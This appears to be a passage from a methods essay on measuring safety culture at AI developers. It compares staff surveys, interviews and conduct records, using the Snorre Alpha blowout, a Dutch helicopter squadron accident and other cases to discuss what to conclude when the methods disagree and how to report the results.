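| 0.60 | 0.52 | −0.05 to 0.83 |

The guess of 0.27 has some basis, since it is the average size of the correlation between staff surveys and the following year's performance at US nuclear plants. But AI developers may differ greatly from those plants, which is a reason not to give the guess much more weight. The same data give estimates from 0.22 to 0.52 depending on the prior, so researchers should publish their priors before collecting scores and show the results with several of them. Deng and colleagues warn that priors dominate the results in small samples, and that an accurate prior could give a satisfactory answer with no data.

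Written case comparison uses the detail that correlations leave out. The people responsible for each method write a short account of every company without seeing the other methods' results. They name the company's strongest and weakest facets, give their evidence, and predict what the other methods will find. Someone who worked on none of the three methods then compares the accounts.

Some matches will occur by luck. If the survey and conduct teams each choose the weakest of eight companies on one facet at random, they have a one in eight chance of agreeing. Over three facets, the chance of at least one match is about one in three. Naming the weakest two companies is a harder test, because the chance of choosing the same pair at random is one in 28.

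Case comparison also makes it easy to explain away an awkward result. A conduct team that expected a company to do well in the survey can always find a reason why it did badly. Written predictions limit this, provided the researchers also publish the ones that fail.

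## What to conclude when the methods disagree

If a developer scores well in a staff survey and badly on its conduct record, one of the methods may be inaccurate, or both may be accurate but measure different things. Researchers outside AI have faced this problem at least twice, when a serious accident followed a favourable survey.

### The Snorre Alpha platform

In 2003, workers on Snorre Alpha, a Norwegian oil and gas platform, answered a safety culture survey. On 28 November 2004, the platform, then operated by Statoil (now Equinor), had a gas blowout. The crew were pulling casing out of a well, which sucked gas up from the reservoir. The gas escaped through a worn section of pipe and came out at the seabed, according to Equinor (2005). Nobody was hurt, but about 200 people worked on the platform and the gas could have exploded. Terra Daily (2005) reports that the Norwegian regulator called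 the blowout one of the most serious incidents ever on the country's continental shelf.

The safety researcher Stian Antonsen later compared the survey with the reports of two investigations into the blowout. Workers surveyed before the blowout believed that people on the platform followed procedures and reported incidents, but the evidence gathered afterwards showed that they did both considerably less than the survey suggested (Strauch, 2015, *Can we examine safety culture in accident investigations, or should we?*).

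Statoil's own inquiry supports the point about procedures. Oil & Gas Journal's *Human error cited for Snorre A gas leak* lists the underlying causes as poor planning, poor understanding of the risk and failure to follow the company's governing documents. Antonsen concluded that the survey had little predictive value, and suggested that workers had become complacent and no longer noticed some hazards.

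Accounts of his method differ. Strauch describes a second survey and more than 150 interviews after the accident, whereas the helicopter study below describes a comparison between one survey and an investigation. If the same workers gave lower answers after the blowout, the accident itself may have changed their opinions, and part of the gap would then come from the timing of the surveys rather than from a difference between methods.

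Other evidence about the platform is more favourable. In *Vulnerability and imagination in the Snorre A gas blowout and recovery*, Wackers and Coeckelbergh (2008) blame a culture of optimising business performance for the conditions that led to the blowout, but credit the crew's imagination with saving the platform. A survey could therefore have been wrong about planning but right about how well the crew would handle an emergency.

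### The helicopter squadron

*‘Ladder’-based safety culture assessments inversely predict safety outcomes* (Boskeljon-Horst, Sillem and Dekker, 2022) is about a Royal Netherlands Air Force squadron that had an accident in October 2013, a few weeks after a safety culture survey. For each of 28 survey items, people chose which of five descriptions best fitted their workplace. The descriptions ranged from "pathological", where people care only about not getting caught, to "generative", where safety is part of every task. Thirty-one of the squadron's 76 members (41%) replied.

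The accident happened while a crew was parking after a training mission. They thought the spot a marshaller had indicated was too small, and chose another without his help. The rotor blades hit a light post during a 270-degree turn. The researchers matched the official investigation's findings to seven of the survey's nine subjects, including these five.

| Subject | Survey | Investigation |
|---|---|---|
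| Breaking rules | 63% said the squadron trusted crews to recognise when to question a rule. | The crew used non-standard radio calls and turned left without the loadmaster's clearance. |
| Freedom to act on safety | 87% said every employee could make and act on their own judgement of safety. | The crew rejected a parking spot they considered unsafe and carried on without a marshaller. |
| Openness | 50% said they shared mistakes as a matter of routine. | The copilot saw the light post but did not mention it. |
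| Awareness of one's own limits | 73% said that watching one another for stress or fatigue was part of the job. | Irritation and distraction affected the crew, who did nothing to counter them. |
| Learning lessons | 39% said nothing changed after a safety report, which was the most common answer. | A helicopter had hit a container while taxiing three years earlier. |

Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues concluded that better survey results predicted worse safety, because investigators named the squadron's apparent strengths as causes of the accident. This case best fits the first row, since crews who felt trusted to depart from rules did so and hit a post.

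Two other rows fit less well. The investigation found a weakness in learning lessons that the survey had already found. On freedom to act, both methods found the same behaviour, and their results differ only on whether it was good. The crew used that freedom to avoid a dangerously small parking spot, but also to taxi without help towards another danger.

### How much one accident can show

The squadron gave itself high marks for nearly everything. On 20 of the 22 survey items that the researchers compared with the investigation, the most common answer was one of the two highest levels. Almost any cause that the investigators found would therefore have been one of the squadron's "strengths". A single organisation can't provide a correlation in either direction, so researchers would need several squadrons to show an inverse relationship, with the higher-scoring ones having more accidents.

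One accident is also weak evidence that a favourable survey was wrong. Suppose, with invented figures, that a well-run squadron has a 2% chance of such an accident in a year and a badly run one a 6% chance. An observer who was 90% confident after the survey that the squadron was well run should still be 75% confident after the accident, since 0.9 × 0.02 / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.06) is 0.75. The survey covered the whole squadron, but the investigation covered only a few minutes of one crew's work, under a commander with less than 60 flight hours in that role.

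The matching may have widened the gap. The researchers had collected the survey data themselves, and nothing in their account suggests that they matched the findings without knowing the survey results. They placed nine findings about awareness of limits at the pathological level. One of the nine was that distraction had reduced the crew's awareness. The accompanying comment was that human attention is limited, which is true in any culture.

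Investigators also knew that the helicopter had hit a light post, so every earlier decision not to mention the post looked like a warning sign. Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues say they cannot rule out hindsight bias in the investigation, but that they minimised it in their own study by using the entire report. Using all of it prevented them from picking convenient findings, but the investigators had already decided what to include.

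Strauch, who worked for the US National Transportation Safety Board, argues that after an accident, investigators should not try to assess safety culture directly. Questionnaires largely measure attitudes, which the accident may have changed, and observing a culture from the inside takes longer than an investigation allows. He also describes a cargo ship that hit a bridge after audits had found only minor problems. Investigators said this good record had made the company complacent. If the ship had passed safely under the bridge, the same record would have counted as evidence of a good culture.

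He recommends examining the company's decisions instead. Investigators ask whether the accident would have happened without a particular error by managers, and then whether the managers disregarded information they had or an obvious danger. In 2009, a Washington subway train hit a stopped train and nine people died. Tests six months earlier had shown that the track circuits there did not detect trains reliably. The operator replaced the parts and later did more maintenance, but the circuits still failed, and managers did not order trains to slow down.

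This test limits hindsight bias because investigators judge managers by what they knew at the time. Some bias remains because investigators start from the accident when they decide which warnings to look for. Managers at other subways may have ignored similar warnings without a crash.

Researchers studying AI developers could reduce the problem by reviewing launches that ended well alongside launches that led to incidents. One person would remove everything dated after each launch from the records, and reviewers who did not know the outcome would look for warnings that leaders had ignored. If ignored warnings were as common before launches that ended well, they would not explain the incidents. Reviewers would probably recognise famous cases such as the Hugging Face breach, so researchers should report the results with and without them.

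The conduct record should also leave out investigators' verdicts on culture. Bye, Rosness and Røyrvik (2015), in *‘Culture’ as a tool and stumbling block for learning*, found that Norwegian accident reports had attributed frequent rule violations to poor safety culture, and that this reasoning may have been circular because the violations were also the evidence of the poor culture. A coder who marked a company down for both the violations and the verdict would count the same facts twice.

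### Patterns of disagreement

Researchers should first check whether random error could explain the gap. If each method's scores have a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of the difference between two scores is √(2 − the sum of their reliabilities). The worked example had reliabilities of 0.74 for the survey and 0.61 for conduct, which gives √0.65, or about 0.81. A company's two scores would have to be about 1.6 standard deviations apart before random error became an unlikely explanation. Even then, with eight companies and three facets there are 24 such gaps, and random error alone would make about one of them that large on average.

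Larger gaps have several possible explanations, and each one implies something that researchers can check.

| Pattern | Possible explanation | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Good survey, poor conduct | Staff are afraid to criticise. | Give a random half of the staff stronger anonymity and see whether they give lower scores. |
| | Staff accept rule-breaking as normal. | Ask how many recent launches went ahead with unfinished safety checks. Staff who think this normal will say so openly and still rate the company highly. |
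| | Staff have low expectations. | Ask them to rate a written description of a mediocre company and see whether they rate it highly. |
| Poor survey, good conduct | Staff are unusually demanding. | Use the same description and see whether they rate it lower than other companies' staff do. |
| | The company reformed recently. | Repeat the survey after six months and see whether scores rise. |
| Survey and interview agree with each other but not with conduct | Employees share a bias. | Put the same questions to former employees who no longer own shares. |
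| | Regulation determines the conduct. | Score only actions that the law does not require and see whether the methods then agree. |
| Teams in one company differ | The company has several cultures. | Survey different people from the same teams and see whether the differences remain. |

Low expectations among staff can reverse the order of two companies in a survey. Suppose employees of developer A rate their company 4.2 out of 5, and employees of developer B rate theirs 3.6. Both groups then read about an invented company that often launches before its safety checks are complete. A's staff give it 3.9 and B's give it 2.1. A's staff therefore rate their own company only 0.3 points above the invented one, while B's staff rate theirs 1.5 points above it. This comparison assumes that people judge the invented company by the same standard as their own employer, and loyalty could prevent that.

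Fear and overconfidence can produce equally favourable survey results, but they call for different remedies. *HSE and culture*, a guide from the Norwegian offshore regulator Havtil, warns that people in organisations with little trust may hide their mistakes because they fear the consequences. It also warns that a belief in one's own robustness can weaken judgement. Stronger anonymity should lower the scores that frightened staff give but make little difference to those from overconfident staff, who already believe their answers.

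If survey ratings are poor because staff remember conditions before a recent reform, people who joined after the reform should give better ratings than those who joined before it. But new employees may be more enthusiastic everywhere, so researchers should compare this gap with the gap between newer and longer-serving staff at other developers. They should also check whether the conduct record looks good only because the company discloses little.

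Surveys and interviews both rely on employees, so they may share a bias that the conduct record lacks. When they agree with each other but not with the company's conduct, researchers should not count them as two independent findings. If employees praise a company that behaves badly, shared bias is the more likely explanation. If they criticise a company that behaves well, regulators may be forcing it to take precautions that its leaders would otherwise skip. Employees may also know about decisions missing from the conduct record, so researchers should ask them for examples before concluding that they are wrong.

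Surveys and interviews can also disagree with each other. Rolfsen (2012), in *Organisational and methodical results from a large scale assessment of safety culture*, found differences between questionnaires and interviews at the Norwegian rail administration, and argued that questionnaires alone are not enough. This supports using both methods, but it does not show which is closer to the truth.

Differences between teams may mean that a company has no single culture to measure. *Understanding and Exploring Safety Culture* (Guldenmund, 2010) contrasts the view that an organisation has one culture with the view that it has several. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter *Don't Worry About the Vase*, has the impression that Anthropic contains differing groups. This is a commentator's impression, not a measurement, but if it is right, a company average could mislead.

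Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues took each item's most common answer as the squadron's culture, but noted that a minority with substantial power can shape a culture more than the majority does. At an AI developer, a few executives may decide whether to launch. If 90% of the staff are cautious and those executives are not, the survey average could be accurate and still predict launch decisions poorly. Researchers can test this by checking whether answers from people who take part in launch decisions match the conduct record better than everyone else's.

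Several explanations may be true at once. A company's safety staff could be frightened while its engineers are confident and its regulator is strict. So researchers should run every check that applies, even after one has given the result they expected.

### Whether surveys, interviews and conduct should match

Some researchers would question whether the methods should agree. Glendon and Stanton, in *Perspectives on Safety Culture*, divide culture into three levels: behaviour, which can be observed; attitudes, which can be inferred or asked about; and core values, which are likely to require long observation from the inside. On this view, a survey mainly captures attitudes, an interview captures attitudes and accounts of behaviour, and a conduct record captures behaviour.

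Guldenmund adopts a model from Schein in which people's deepest assumptions are hidden even from themselves, so asking about them directly won't reveal them. Suppose employees at a developer sincerely praise caution while its leaders rush every launch. Both groups may share an unspoken belief that the world is safest if their company builds advanced AI first. The disagreement between the survey and the conduct record would then be a clue to the culture rather than a fault in either method.

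This is a good reason not to discard a method just because it disagrees with the others, but it does little to justify a single culture score. Guldenmund acknowledges that the model is compatible with both agreement and disagreement between what people say and what they do. Neither result is therefore evidence for the model unless researchers predict in advance which one they will find.

Anyone who averages the three methods' results also needs to explain how those results are connected. For example, if employees expect reprisals, they report fewer problems, so leaders learn about risks later and launch with more of them unresolved. This explanation is useful because it can be tested. If it is correct, low survey scores for raising concerns should be followed by worse conduct on launches.

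A publisher would not need such a link if it presented the composite as a list of things it values, much as a university ranking can combine teaching and research even if they are unrelated. The publisher would then have to defend the weight it gave each part, and could not claim that the total measured one underlying culture.

Evidence could favour either view. If the methods observe different layers, each should give similar results when repeated, and the gaps between them should last. The methods should also predict different outcomes. For example, survey scores might predict resignations, while conduct scores predict incidents. The most persuasive evidence would be an observer spending months inside a company and then correctly predicting where its words and actions would next diverge. Guldenmund's research procedure includes a similar step, in which researchers predict the situations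 where an assumption must be visible and then check whether it is.

If there is a common culture, survey scores for a facet should predict later conduct on that facet better than conduct on other facets, and scores and conduct should change together after a reform. The moderate correlations at US nuclear plants support a general link between surveys and later performance, but not this match between facets. If a method gives different results each time researchers repeat it under the same conditions, its results support neither view because the measurement is poor.

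### Reporting the results

Researchers should publish the score for every facet by every method before they publish any composite. These invented scores, out of 100, show why.

| Facet | P: survey | P: interview | P: conduct | Q: survey | Q: interview | Q: conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety before schedule | 80 | 70 | 30 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Raising concerns | 75 | 70 | 35 | 65 | 60 | 55 |
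| Learning from incidents | 70 | 65 | 45 | 55 | 60 | 65 |

Developers P and Q both average 60 overall and on each facet. Q gets middling scores from every method, but P's employees describe a much safer company than its conduct record indicates. A regulator would have reason to investigate P, but could not tell it apart from Q using the overall or facet averages. Missing scores should stay blank in the table, because filling them with an average would create agreement that nobody observed.

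Before collecting data, researchers should also state which results would count as failure. With eight companies, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation between two methods lies entirely above zero only if the observed correlation is above about 0.70, and entirely below 0.5 only if it is below about −0.32. A study could therefore count a correlation above 0.70 as support for agreement, one below −0.32 as a failure to reach 0.5, and anything in between as inconclusive. If the true correlation were 0.42, as in the worked example, the result would be inconclusive about four times in five.

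The study will probably not settle whether the methods agree, and it is better for researchers to say so beforehand than to choose easier thresholds so that they have a result to announce. They can also add tests that depend less on the number of companies. For instance, they could specify how far scores must fall when anonymity is stronger before they will attribute favourable survey results to fear.

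The plan should also state that if the methods fail the test for a facet, researchers will leave that facet out of any overall score but still publish each method's results for it. They should follow this rule even when the failure affects a company they expected to do well.
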